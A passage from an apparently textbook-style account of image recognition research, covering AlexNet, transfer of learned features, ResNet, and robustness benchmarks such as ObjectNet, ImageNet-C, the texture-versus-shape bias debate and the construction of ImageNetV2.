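|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 96 of 11 × 11 × 3 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 35,000 |
| Convolution 2 | 256 of 5 × 5 × 48 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 307,000 |
| Convolution 3 | 384 of 3 × 3 × 256 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 885,000 |
| Convolution 4 | 384 of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 664,000 |
| Convolution 5 | 256 of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 443,000 |
| Fully connected 6 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 37.8 million |
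| Fully connected 7 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Fully connected 8 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.1 million |

AlexNet has about 61 million parameters, less than 4% of them in the convolutional layers. Yet removing any of the middle convolutional layers raised top-1 error by about 2 points.

The network was too big for one graphics card of the time, which had 3 gigabytes of memory, so the team put half the filters on each of two cards. The cards exchanged results only at certain layers, so the filters in the second layer are 48 maps deep, although the first layer produces 96. Training took five to six days, for about 90 passes through the images.

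Rectified units made this practical. Earlier networks mostly used functions such as $\tanh(x)$, which flatten out for large inputs, so the gradient there is close to zero and learning slows. In a small four-layer network, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that rectified units reached 25% training error six times faster than tanh units. They wrote that they could not have experimented with networks this large using the older functions.

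The other difficulty was overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images and does poorly on new ones. The team used two remedies. The first, augmentation, alters the training images in ways that leave the label correct. The program cut random 224 × 224 patches out of 256 × 256 images, mirrored half of them, and randomly shifted the colours to imitate changes in lighting. The second, dropout, set each output in the first two fully connected layers to zero with probability 0.5 for each training image, so that no unit could rely on a particular other unit being present. At test time the network used all the units and halved their outputs. The network overfitted substantially if either remedy was removed.

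Most of the other parts made modest differences on their own. Using a second graphics card to double the number of filters lowered top-5 error by 1.2 points. Scaling each response by those of neighbouring filters lowered it by another 1.2, although the Stanford notes report that later networks gained little or nothing from this step. Averaging the predictions for ten crops of each test image lowered it by 1.3 points, and letting the pooling windows overlap lowered it by 0.3. On the 2010 challenge images, where the test labels are public, AlexNet had a top-5 error of 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best published Fisher-vector method, and none of these parts accounts for that gap alone.

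What the network learned also fits the argument for learned features. Many of the 96 first-layer filters detected edges at particular angles and widths, much like the measurements people had designed by hand, and others detected blobs of colour. Krizhevsky and colleagues compared images by the 4,096 numbers in the last layer before the scores. The training images closest to a photograph of an elephant showed other elephants in various poses, even when the pixels had little in common.

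### Data or design in 2012

People usually quote AlexNet's winning error as 15.3%, but ImageNet lists two entries from the Toronto team. The 15.3% entry averaged seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet database, which then held about 15 million images in 22,000 categories. So the rule that teams used only the supplied images did not hold strictly that year. The other entry averaged five networks trained only on the supplied images and had an error of 16.4%, the figure *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives for 2012.

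The extra images made little difference to the outcome, accounting for at most 1.1 of the 10.9 points between the winning entry and the runner-up. For a single network, pretraining on the full database, which had twelve times as many images, lowered the error from 18.2% to 16.6%, and the pretrained network also had an additional convolutional layer. By comparison, replacing Fisher vectors with a single network lowered the error by about 8 points.

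AlexNet also beat the runner-up on nearly all of the thousand categories, according to the organisers' analysis on the ImageNet site. In the task that also required a box around the object, its error was 33.5%, compared with 50.0% for the next team. That was still more than twice its error for labels alone, so the network often classified an object correctly but failed to locate it.

### Reusing the features

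A network could do well on ImageNet by learning features that suit only ImageNet. *DeCAF* (Donahue, Jia et al., 2013) tested for this by training a copy of AlexNet on the challenge images, freezing its weights and using the activations of its later layers as features for other tasks. Only a simple classifier on top, such as a linear SVM, was trained on the new images.

One of their tests directly measured distribution shift. The Office dataset contains Amazon product photographs, digital SLR photographs and low-quality webcam images of office objects. Donahue and colleagues compared the network's features with SURF, a hand-engineered descriptor in the same family as SIFT. The figures below are for an SVM recognising objects in the webcam images.

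| Labelled images used to train the SVM | SURF | Network features |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 11.1% | 52.2% |
| Digital SLR | 38.8% | 91.5% |
| A few webcam images | 51.1% | 78.3% |
| Amazon and a few webcam images | 23.2% | 80.7% |

Adding the Amazon photographs to the webcam training images cut accuracy by more than half with SURF but raised it slightly with the network's features. The shift between the two cameras had more or less disappeared, but a large one remained between Amazon and the webcam. Training on Amazon photographs alone gave 52.2% accuracy on webcam images, well short of the 78.3% from training on a few webcam images.

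The comparison was not quite even, because the network had already trained on 1.2 million web photographs and SURF required no training. Donahue and colleagues reported a useful control in a footnote on a different dataset. With random weights, the same network produced features that did about as well as traditional hand-designed ones. The gain therefore came from what the network had learned and not from its layout alone, although the experiment cannot separate the effect of learning from the variety of the training images.

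Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, tested a longer list of tasks. They trained a linear SVM on 4,096 features per image from OverFeat, a network similar to AlexNet trained on the 2013 challenge images. They then repeated the test with 16 versions of each image, made by cropping, rotating and mirroring, and with a small rescaling of the features.

| Task | Best earlier method without a network | Network features | With altered copies of the images |
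|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (PASCAL VOC 2007) | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| Indoor scenes | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| Bird species | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| Flower species | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |
| Attributes of people, such as "has glasses" | 69.9 | 70.8 | 73.0 |

The scores are mean average precision for objects and attributes, and accuracy for the rest. Some of the earlier methods had extra help. The best bird method used marked positions of beaks, wings and other parts, and the best flower method first separated the flower from its background. The plain features lost on three of the five tasks. They won only with the altered copies, and the experiment does not show how much the older features would have gained from the same treatment.

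The paper is partly written as a conversation between a professor and a student, in which the professor concludes, "It's all about the features!" The results were more mixed on a harder test, finding other photographs of the same building or object, the task for which researchers had developed many of the SIFT methods. Razavian and colleagues left out methods that check whether the matching points agree geometrically. Compared with the rest, the network's features scored slightly higher on three collections, including one of items photographed from four viewpoints (91.1 to 89.3). They scored lower on a collection of Oxford buildings (68.0 to 81.7) and on sculptures (42.3 to 45.4), where a method that describes an object's boundaries did better. Sculptures are smooth and have little texture, so this collection tests how well features capture shape.

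### Deeper networks

Networks kept improving after 2012. GoogLeNet won the ImageNet challenge in 2014 with a top-5 error of 6.7%, and a Microsoft team won in 2015 with ResNet, at 3.57%. The team had to solve the problem that adding layers eventually made networks worse.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, showed that overfitting was not the reason deeper networks performed worse. They trained two ordinary networks on ImageNet, one with 18 layers and one with 34, and the deeper one had a higher error even on the training images. A 34-layer network could match the 18-layer one by copying it and adding 16 layers that pass their input through unchanged, but training failed to find a solution that good.

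Their remedy was to make passing the input through the default. They added a skip connection around each pair of layers, which carries the input $x$ past the pair and adds it to what the pair computes:

$$y = \mathcal{F}(x) + x$$

If the two layers should ideally leave $x$ unchanged, training only has to push the weights in $\mathcal{F}$ towards zero. That is easier than learning to reproduce $x$ through two layers of filters. Where $x$ and $y$ have the same dimensions, the connection adds no weights.

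| Depth | Top-1 error, ordinary network | Top-1 error, with skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 34 layers | 28.5% | 25.0% |

The skip connections barely changed the shallow network's error but lowered the deeper one's by 3.5 points. Kaiming He and colleagues then built a 152-layer network that needed 11.3 billion multiply-adds per image, fewer than the 19.6 billion of VGG-19, a 19-layer network from the year before. The 3.57% error came from averaging the predictions of several residual networks.

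ResNet's result is probably the best evidence for the learned-features account. It trained on the same 1.28 million images that teams had in 2012, yet error fell by more than three quarters, from 16.4% in 2012 to 3.57%, so more labelled photographs cannot explain the drop. The result also shows that people were still designing, but had moved from writing rules for features to choosing network layouts in which features are easier to learn.

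### The human figure

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94% and claimed to be the first published result below 5.1%, the figure quoted for human performance. The textbook mentioned above credits ResNet with being first, but ResNet came out ten months later.

In the study by Russakovsky and colleagues, the 5.1% human error rate comes from one well-practised annotator who labelled 1,500 images. With that sample size, chance could shift the rate by about a percentage point either way, so 4.94% and 5.1% are not meaningfully different. The annotator also used an interface that showed 13 example photographs beside each class name, which few people would ordinarily have.

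In the same study, Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that an "optimistic" human annotator would have an error of 2.4% on 204 images, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet, or about five images against ten. On the larger sample, the annotator missed about 76 images and GoogLeNet about 100, but they had only 30 of these errors in common.

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warns that beating the human figure on this dataset does not mean machine vision is better than human vision in general. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020) revisited the comparison in a year-long study with five trained labellers.

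### Why it did not happen in the 1990s

Yann LeCun developed the first successful convolutional networks around 1990, and the best known, LeNet, read handwritten digits and postcodes. AlexNet, from 2012, has a very similar layout but is larger and deeper. If learning the features was the decisive step, it is odd that its benefits took more than fifteen years to appear.

Part of the answer is the amount of labelled data. Before ImageNet, most labelled collections held tens of thousands of images. By a rough measure from Krizhevsky and colleagues, choosing one label out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, so their 1.2 million labels supplied about 12 million bits. That was too little to train their network of 60 million weights without augmentation and dropout. By the same measure, the usual Caltech 101 training set, with 30 images per class, supplies about 20,000 bits.

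Hand-engineered features were the better choice at that scale, and researchers who preferred SIFT in 2009 were reading the evidence correctly. Donahue and colleagues report that a method combining five hand-engineered features scored 84.3% on Caltech 101 that year, while a two-layer convolutional network scored 65.5%. Their own learned features scored 86.9%, but only because the network had first trained on ImageNet.

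Computing was the other part. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that training large convolutional networks on high-resolution images had required too much computation until graphics cards became fast enough. Their network took five or six days to train on two cards, which was close to the longest they would tolerate. With the older activation functions, training would have taken about a month if the sixfold speed-up from rectified units carried over to the full network.

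The other 2012 entries are good evidence that learned features deserve credit for the improvement, along with data and computing. Those teams had the same images and plenty of adjustable weights. The Oxford team described each photograph with two Fisher vectors of about 135,000 numbers each and trained a linear SVM for each of the thousand classes. This gave it some 270 million learned weights, over four times as many as AlexNet, but its error was still 27.3%. All of those weights were in the final classifier, which could use only the information that SIFT and the colour statistics had kept.

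## The case that ImageNet networks learned the wrong cues

A network that learns features from pixels can keep information that SIFT discards, but nothing in its training makes it keep the information a person would use. It can pick up an accidental cue, just as an SVM can learn to treat tablecloths as evidence of teapots. If most photographs of wolves show snow, a network can lower its loss by responding to snow. *Spoken ObjectNet* (2021) mentions classifiers that fail to recognise wolves without a snowy background.

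An ordinary test set cannot reveal that a network relies on the wrong cue. Suppose 90 out of every 100 wolf photographs show snow, in both the training and test sets, and photographs of other animals never do. A network that responds only to snow gets 90% of the test wolves right, and a network that has learned what a wolf looks like might score about the same. The two differ mainly on the wolves without snow. ImageNet's training and validation images came from the same sources, so they share such regularities.

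To find out which cue a network uses, researchers need images in which that cue no longer predicts the label. Several groups made such images in 2018 and 2019, and the networks that had done well in the ImageNet challenge did badly on every set.

### ObjectNet: photographs taken to order

People tend to photograph a chair upright, on a floor, from standing height. To avoid these habits, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) commissioned new photographs for *ObjectNet*. They paid crowd workers to pose objects in their own homes, telling each worker which kind of object to use and assigning its rotation, background and viewpoint at random. The background therefore had no relation to the label, so a network gained nothing by relying on typical backgrounds.

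ObjectNet has 50,000 images, as many as ImageNet's validation set, in 313 classes. Barbu and colleagues scored networks only on the 113 classes that are also in ImageNet, since an ImageNet network has no output for the rest. These shared classes were only slightly harder than the average ImageNet class, so the choice of classes explains little of the drop in accuracy.

Six networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The networks that were more accurate on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet. The drop was roughly three to four times as large as on Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet test set, which still used photographs people had chosen to put on the web.

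Barbu and colleagues also tried to stop later researchers from raising their scores by training on ObjectNet. The dataset has no training set, and its licence forbids updating a model's weights on its images. Each image has a one-pixel red border that lets anyone search for copies in other collections, and testers must remove it before testing. When Barbu and colleagues fine-tuned networks on ObjectNet images as an experiment, accuracy rose only a little.

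Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the comparison was unfair. Most ImageNet photographs show one object close up, whereas a photograph taken in someone's kitchen may show a banana among plates, a kettle and a bread bin. If the label is "banana", a network that answers "plate" is marked wrong even though there is a plate in the photograph. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images of the shared classes, then ran six networks on both the boxed regions and the whole photographs.

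The boxes raised accuracy by about 20 to 30 points, and from 27% to 70% for bananas. The gain over the scores that Barbu and colleagues had published was only about 10 to 15 points, because Borji's own whole-image scores were lower than theirs. Their code was not available, and he suspected that they had prepared the images differently or averaged predictions over several altered versions of each one. The smaller gain is the safer one to use, and it means the boxes recover between a fifth and two fifths of the loss. Borji calculated that even if the full 30 points were added to the published scores, a gap of at least 15 points would remain.

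The boxes also give the networks help they did not get on ImageNet, and the experiment cannot separate two possible explanations for the gain. Cropping makes the task fairer by removing other objects that compete for the label, but it also removes the random background, which is one of the things ObjectNet was meant to test. If a kitchen counter pushes a network towards "plate" when the picture shows a banana, the gain from cropping is evidence that the network relies on context.

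Borji's follow-up, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), goes further and suggests that the drop could come from training on pictures of single objects alone. That seems too strong, because his first analysis still left a drop of 15 points or more. He accepted there that networks "suffer drastically" on ObjectNet, and attributed the remaining drop to the dataset's wider range of viewpoints, rotations, occlusion and individual objects.

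Some ObjectNet images are hard for people as well. Borji collected dozens that he thought people would struggle with, including pictures of a tennis racket and a shovel, and also found a few wrong labels. Barbu and colleagues reported human accuracy of about 95% from a pilot study, but their participants named the objects present in a scene, which is easier than guessing which one the label refers to. The 40 to 45 point drop in accuracy therefore reflects clutter and difficult pictures as well as the loss of the usual viewpoint and setting. That loss probably explains a large part of the drop, but neither study measures its effect separately.

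### ImageNet-C: the same photographs, damaged

A second approach damages images that a network already handles, in controlled amounts. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) wrote programs for 15 types of corruption and applied each at five levels of severity to ImageNet's validation images. The resulting 75 damaged versions of the set make up ImageNet-C. Because the photographs are otherwise the same, any extra errors must come from the damage.

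The corruptions imitate things that happen to real pictures. Gaussian noise resembles the grain of a photograph taken in poor light, motion blur comes from a moving camera, and compression artefacts come from saving a file at low quality. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 types, and supplied four others, such as mud spattered on the lens, for development.

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so a plain average of the errors would mostly reflect the hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors to put all 15 on one scale. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the top-1 error of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

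$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 types. AlexNet scores 100% by definition and lower is better. The results for ResNet-50 are

| Group | Corruption errors, in % | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 80, shot 82, impulse 83 | 245 |
| Blur | defocus 75, frosted glass 89, motion 78, zoom 80 | 322 |
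| Weather | snow 78, frost 75, fog 66, brightness 57 | 276 |
| Digital | contrast 71, elastic stretching 85, pixelation 77, JPEG compression 77 | 310 |

The sum is 1,153, and dividing by 15 gives 76.9. The published figure is 76.7, which comes from the unrounded values.

ResNet-50 is clearly better than AlexNet by this measure, but it was already much better on clean images, with 23.9% error against 43.5%, a ratio of 55%. If it had kept the same proportional advantage on corrupted images, every entry in the table would be about 55. Only the brightness entry is close to that, and most of the advantage disappears on images seen through frosted glass.

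To separate robustness from general accuracy, Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much each network's error rises above its own clean error:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

Corruption error and relative corruption error can rank two networks differently. In an invented example, AlexNet's errors at a corruption's five severities are 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95%, and ResNet-50's are 35, 46, 58, 69 and 80%. ResNet-50 has the lower error at every severity, and its corruption error is 288/375, or 77%. Relative corruption error first subtracts each network's clean error. AlexNet's five errors exceed its clean error by a total of 157.5 points, and ResNet-50's exceed its own by 168.5, so ResNet-50's relative corruption error is 168.5/157.5, or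 107%, slightly worse than AlexNet's.

The real figures are similar. ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105.0%, compared with AlexNet's 100%. "Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" concluded that robustness to corruption had barely changed between the two networks and that the lower mCE mostly reflected higher accuracy in general. ResNet-50 is still the better choice for a foggy road, because it makes fewer errors on corrupted images. But the learned-features account predicts that better features should also degrade more gracefully, and the relative measure shows no such improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

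Networks that are more accurate on clean images are not always more robust. DenseNet-121, which feeds each layer's output to many later layers, had an error rate of 25.6% on clean images, higher than ResNet-50's, but its mCE (73.4%) and relative mCE (92.8%) were lower.

Even very slight changes to an image could alter the label. Hendrycks and Dietterich made short sequences in which an image changes slightly from one frame to the next. When the object gradually changed in size, an 18-layer ResNet's top prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time, or four or five times in 30 frames.

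The corruptions in ImageNet-C are synthetic, and Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts is a weak guide to performance on natural ones. ImageNet-C also does not identify which cue fails. But noise and blur both damage the fine detail of surfaces and leave the outlines of large objects mostly visible, which is why people can usually still name what is in the picture. It would make sense for the networks to fail on these images if they relied on surface detail.

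### The cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this idea directly in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They first compared people and networks on black silhouettes and line drawings of objects, which people recognised far better. But a network trained on photographs has never seen a silhouette, so its errors could come from the unfamiliar style rather than from a failure to use shape.

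They therefore made more natural-looking images, each with two possible answers. Starting with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, they combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels until a trained network's responses match the first picture in layout and the second in overall statistics, which ignore position. The four networks under test had classified all the source pictures correctly.

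This gave 1,280 images in 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle, clock and truck. Each participant saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise that limits further processing, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and said there was no right answer. The networks classified the same images, with their thousand outputs grouped into the same 16 categories.

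The result is a ratio. If $n_s$ is the number of images labelled by shape and $n_t$ the number labelled by texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

On images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, people had a shape bias of 95.9%, meaning that 95.9% of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture matched the shape. Shape bias was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The standard ResNet-50 labelled an image of a cat with elephant skin an Indian elephant, with a probability of 64%.

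A possible reason is that networks can do well on ImageNet without using shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, which are versions of ResNet-50 that combine evidence from small patches without information about how the patches fit together. A BagNet with patches 9 pixels wide had a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet, and one with 33-pixel patches had 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. If small patches of fur and metal predict the label this well, training puts little pressure on a network to use outlines.

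### Training on paintings

If ImageNet's textures caused the networks' preference for texture, removing them from the training images should change it. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. In Stylized-ImageNet, a lemur keeps its outline but may have the brushwork of a seascape, so surface detail no longer predicts the label. The 9-pixel BagNet reached only 10.0% top-5 accuracy when trained and tested on these images, which suggests that the repainting removed the useful local patterns.

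A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, against 22% for the same architecture trained on the original ImageNet photographs. The convolutional architecture therefore does not prevent a network from using shape. Stylised training also made the network more accurate on images with noise, altered contrast and several other distortions, although it had trained on none of them. On blurred images, however, it was less accurate than the network trained on the photographs.

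The price was a drop in ordinary accuracy, which Geirhos and colleagues recovered by mixing the two kinds of image.

| Training images for ResNet-50 | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet | Object detection on PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then ImageNet alone | 76.7% | 75.1 |

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the better detection scores to shape, since drawing a box around an object depends on its outline. Their results only partly support this. The network trained only on images restyled as paintings had a shape bias of 81% but detected objects no better than the ordinary network. Scores improved only when training included both restyled and ordinary images, and the greater variety of training images could explain the gains equally well.

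Hendrycks and Dietterich confirmed the gain on corrupted images, finding that training ResNet-50 on both ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet lowered its mean corruption error from 76.7% to 69.3%. But this result also shows only that stylised training helps, not that shape bias is the reason.

### Where the preference comes from

Training on style-transferred images changes what a network learns, but these images are unlike those people learn to see from. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether ordinary changes to the training images would have the same effect.

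They first tested whether convolutional networks find shape harder to learn than texture. One of their tests used large letters built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of little S's. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the large letter or the small ones, and both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately. The preference for texture therefore seemed to come from training on ImageNet.

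The networks' reliance on texture came partly from random cropping, a routine way to get more out of the training images. The standard recipe cuts a random region from each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it to full size. A crop of an elephant may show only skin. When Hermann and colleagues trained on the centre of each photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

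They then added alterations one at a time, each applied to half of the training images, and measured top-1 accuracy on ImageNet and on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings.

| Training, each row adding to the one above | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
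| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Alterations to three quarters of the images | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The last network chose shape over texture in most conflicts, even though it had not trained on any paintings. By comparison, Hermann and colleagues found that replacing convolution with attention, a way of combining information from different positions, made little difference (20.2% against 23.2%). They concluded that people and networks may differ mainly in the images they learn from.

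The same table casts doubt on the idea that shape bias produces robustness. Colour distortion and blur together raised accuracy on sketches by 6.6 points without lowering ImageNet accuracy. In the second half of the table, shape bias rose from 30.7% to 62.2%, but accuracy on sketches rose by only 1.5 points and ImageNet accuracy fell by 5.7 points. If shape bias made networks better at recognising sketches, the larger gain should have come in the second half.

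Hermann and colleagues also found that the networks' internal features contained a good deal of shape information, even though the final labels favored texture. They froze AlexNet's convolutional layers and trained two simple classifiers on their output, one to name the shape in the conflict images and one to name the texture. The shape classifier was right 77.9% of the time and the texture classifier 65.6%. The information about shape shrank in the fully connected layers that followed.

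### Disputes over the test

The shape bias ratio leaves out every image that a network labels as something other than the shape or the texture. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, the standard ResNet-50 named the shape in 11.7% of the images and the texture in 48.4%. That gives a shape bias of 11.7/(11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%, which excludes the other 39.9% of the images. Geirhos and colleagues had acknowledged in a footnote that a substantial share of their images seemed hard for both people and networks.

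Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that networks with very different accuracy can have the same shape bias. A network that names the shape in 80% of images and the texture in 20% scores the same as one that names them in 8% and 2%. A network's score can therefore rise because it has become better at shape, or only because it has become worse at texture. Both happened in Hermann and colleagues' experiment, where the share of images labelled by shape rose from 11.7% to 38.3% and the share labelled by texture fell from 48.4% to 23.3%.

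Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures in the original test. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. The low agreement on textures makes it less surprising that people shown a cat with elephant skin tended to call it a cat.

They also object to the test's grouping of a thousand labels into 16. If a network's first guess for an image is "jigsaw puzzle", which is in none of the 16 groups, and its second is "Indian elephant", the test ignores the first and records a choice of texture. Across the ImageNet-trained networks they tried, the top guess matched the shape in 20% of the images and the texture in 30% when guesses were restricted to the 16 groups. With the full list, the figures were 4% and 21%. This undermines the test, since about three quarters of the images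 then get neither answer. But the networks' preference for texture over shape also grows, from three to two to about five to one.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make three further objections. First, the texture pictures contain shape information. Several consist of many copies of one object, such as rows of bottles, and a bottle's outline survives the transfer. Second, the transferred texture covers the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it, so a network that adds up evidence from all positions receives more evidence for the texture. Third, the participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

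In their own experiment, they removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They showed 20 people 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories for 200 milliseconds each, with written category names instead of icons. Cutting a photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces destroys its overall shape. A 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts, which they call local shape. A smoothing filter that keeps strong edges weakens texture, and converting the image to grey removes colour. The figures below are percentages of the accuracy on the original photographs.

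| | Overall shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |

A network that only counted patches of texture should lose little accuracy when the patches are shuffled. The standard ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy when patches were shuffled on a 6 × 6 grid, but only a fifth when the texture was weakened. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mostly on local shape, and that researchers had mistaken this for a preference for texture in the older experiment. The modern training recipe, with longer schedules and more varied alterations of the images, brought the network much closer to people, though a CLIP model came closest.

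The paper's title claims more than these numbers support. The filter removed much less texture than the shuffling removed shape, so the comparison between the cues is uneven. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, images filtered at a nearly identical setting kept 52% of their fine detail, while images shuffled on the 6 × 6 grid kept 18% of their edge structure. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, as they acknowledge. When the texture was weakened, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 lost 20%. The network may therefore depend more on local shape than on texture, but still depend on texture far more than a person does.

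Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on medical images and on aerial photographs, and found that the medical networks depended more on colour and the aerial ones more on texture. These results do support Hermann and colleagues on the importance of training data.

Kim and colleagues replaced the blended images with a new collection that presents each cue in a pure form. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as brain coral. The score for each cue uses the position $r_i$ of the correct label in the network's full ranking of labels for image $i$:

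$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A correct label adds 1 to the score if the network ranks it first, a half if second and a tenth if tenth. A network's texture preference is its texture score divided by the sum of its texture and shape scores. For ResNet-50 this was 0.77 on the old images and 0.49, almost exactly balanced, on the new ones. Among 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways, those that were more accurate on ImageNet scored higher on both cues.

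This is a fairer measure of what a network can do with each cue, but a less direct answer to the original question of what a network does when the cues disagree. Kim and colleagues also validated their test partly by checking that training methods designed to encourage the use of shape raised the measured shape preference, so the test's agreement with expectations is not independent evidence that it is right.

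*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks recognize overall shape, without setting shape against texture. The researchers used an image generator to make sets of 16 square tiles that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same tiles, so their textures are the same. A network gets credit only if it names both pictures correctly. BagNets did little better than the 1 in 81 expected from guessing among the nine categories.

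Training on stylised images greatly raised shape bias but left this score almost unchanged. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny pixel changes computed to fool it, had the same effect. Kim and colleagues also found that adversarial training had no significant effect on shape preference on their own images, although it seemed to increase it strongly on the cue-conflict test. Both tests, though built quite differently, therefore indicate that a network can score higher on the cue-conflict test without becoming better at recognising an object's overall form.

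Doshi and colleagues still write that current models rely mainly on local texture. Much of their disagreement with Burgert and colleagues is over what counts as texture. A patch of a wolf's muzzle contains both fur and the edge of a jaw. Doshi and colleagues count the patch as texture, while Burgert and colleagues would count some of it as local shape. Both sets of results fit a network that relies on the contents of small regions and makes limited use of their arrangement. Saying that networks rely on texture is too simple, but saying that ImageNet networks with standard training rely on local cues would be defensible.

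It is less clear whether a stronger shape bias makes networks more robust. Burgert and colleagues cite one study in which stylised training improved robustness independently of shape bias. They also cite Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), who found that neither bias reliably predicted how well networks generalise.

Researchers still use the cue-conflict test, but some interpret its results more cautiously than others. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) uses a version built from small ImageNet images as evidence that standard networks prioritise texture and that language guidance greatly reduces their reliance on it. *The Shape of Events* (2026), published a month earlier, reports a similar shift towards shape after training meant to favour edges, but describes it only as a change of preference. It supports this with a shuffling test, in which the edge-trained network's accuracy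 fell faster than the original's as the shuffled pieces got smaller.

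## Does a better network design make recognition more robust?

Between AlexNet in 2012 and PNASNet-5L in 2018, top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rose from 56.5% to about 83%, although the networks trained on the same labelled photographs. If the newer networks also learned a more general way of recognising objects, they should lose less accuracy than the older ones when the images change. To test this, researchers need to run many networks on two test sets that differ in a known way.

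### How the new test set came about

ImageNetV2 suits this purpose because Recht and colleagues tried to change as little as possible. They searched Flickr for each class using its WordNet synonyms, starting with photographs from the year after the 2012 challenge data was released. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might depend on a network trained on ImageNet, which would favour pictures that are easy for such networks to classify. The searches produced 208,145 candidates.

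As with the original ImageNet, paid workers marked the pictures that showed each class. This time, every grid of 48 pictures also included at least six images from the original validation set, so the team could measure how often the same workers chose old and new pictures. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who marked it. For each class, the team sorted the old images into five bands by selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the old teapots had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new teapots came from that band.

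Finally, over 33 rounds, the researchers checked every image themselves and replaced wrong labels and near-duplicates. These checks raised a ResNet's accuracy on the new set by about 4 points, so they did not cause the drop of 11 to 14 points.

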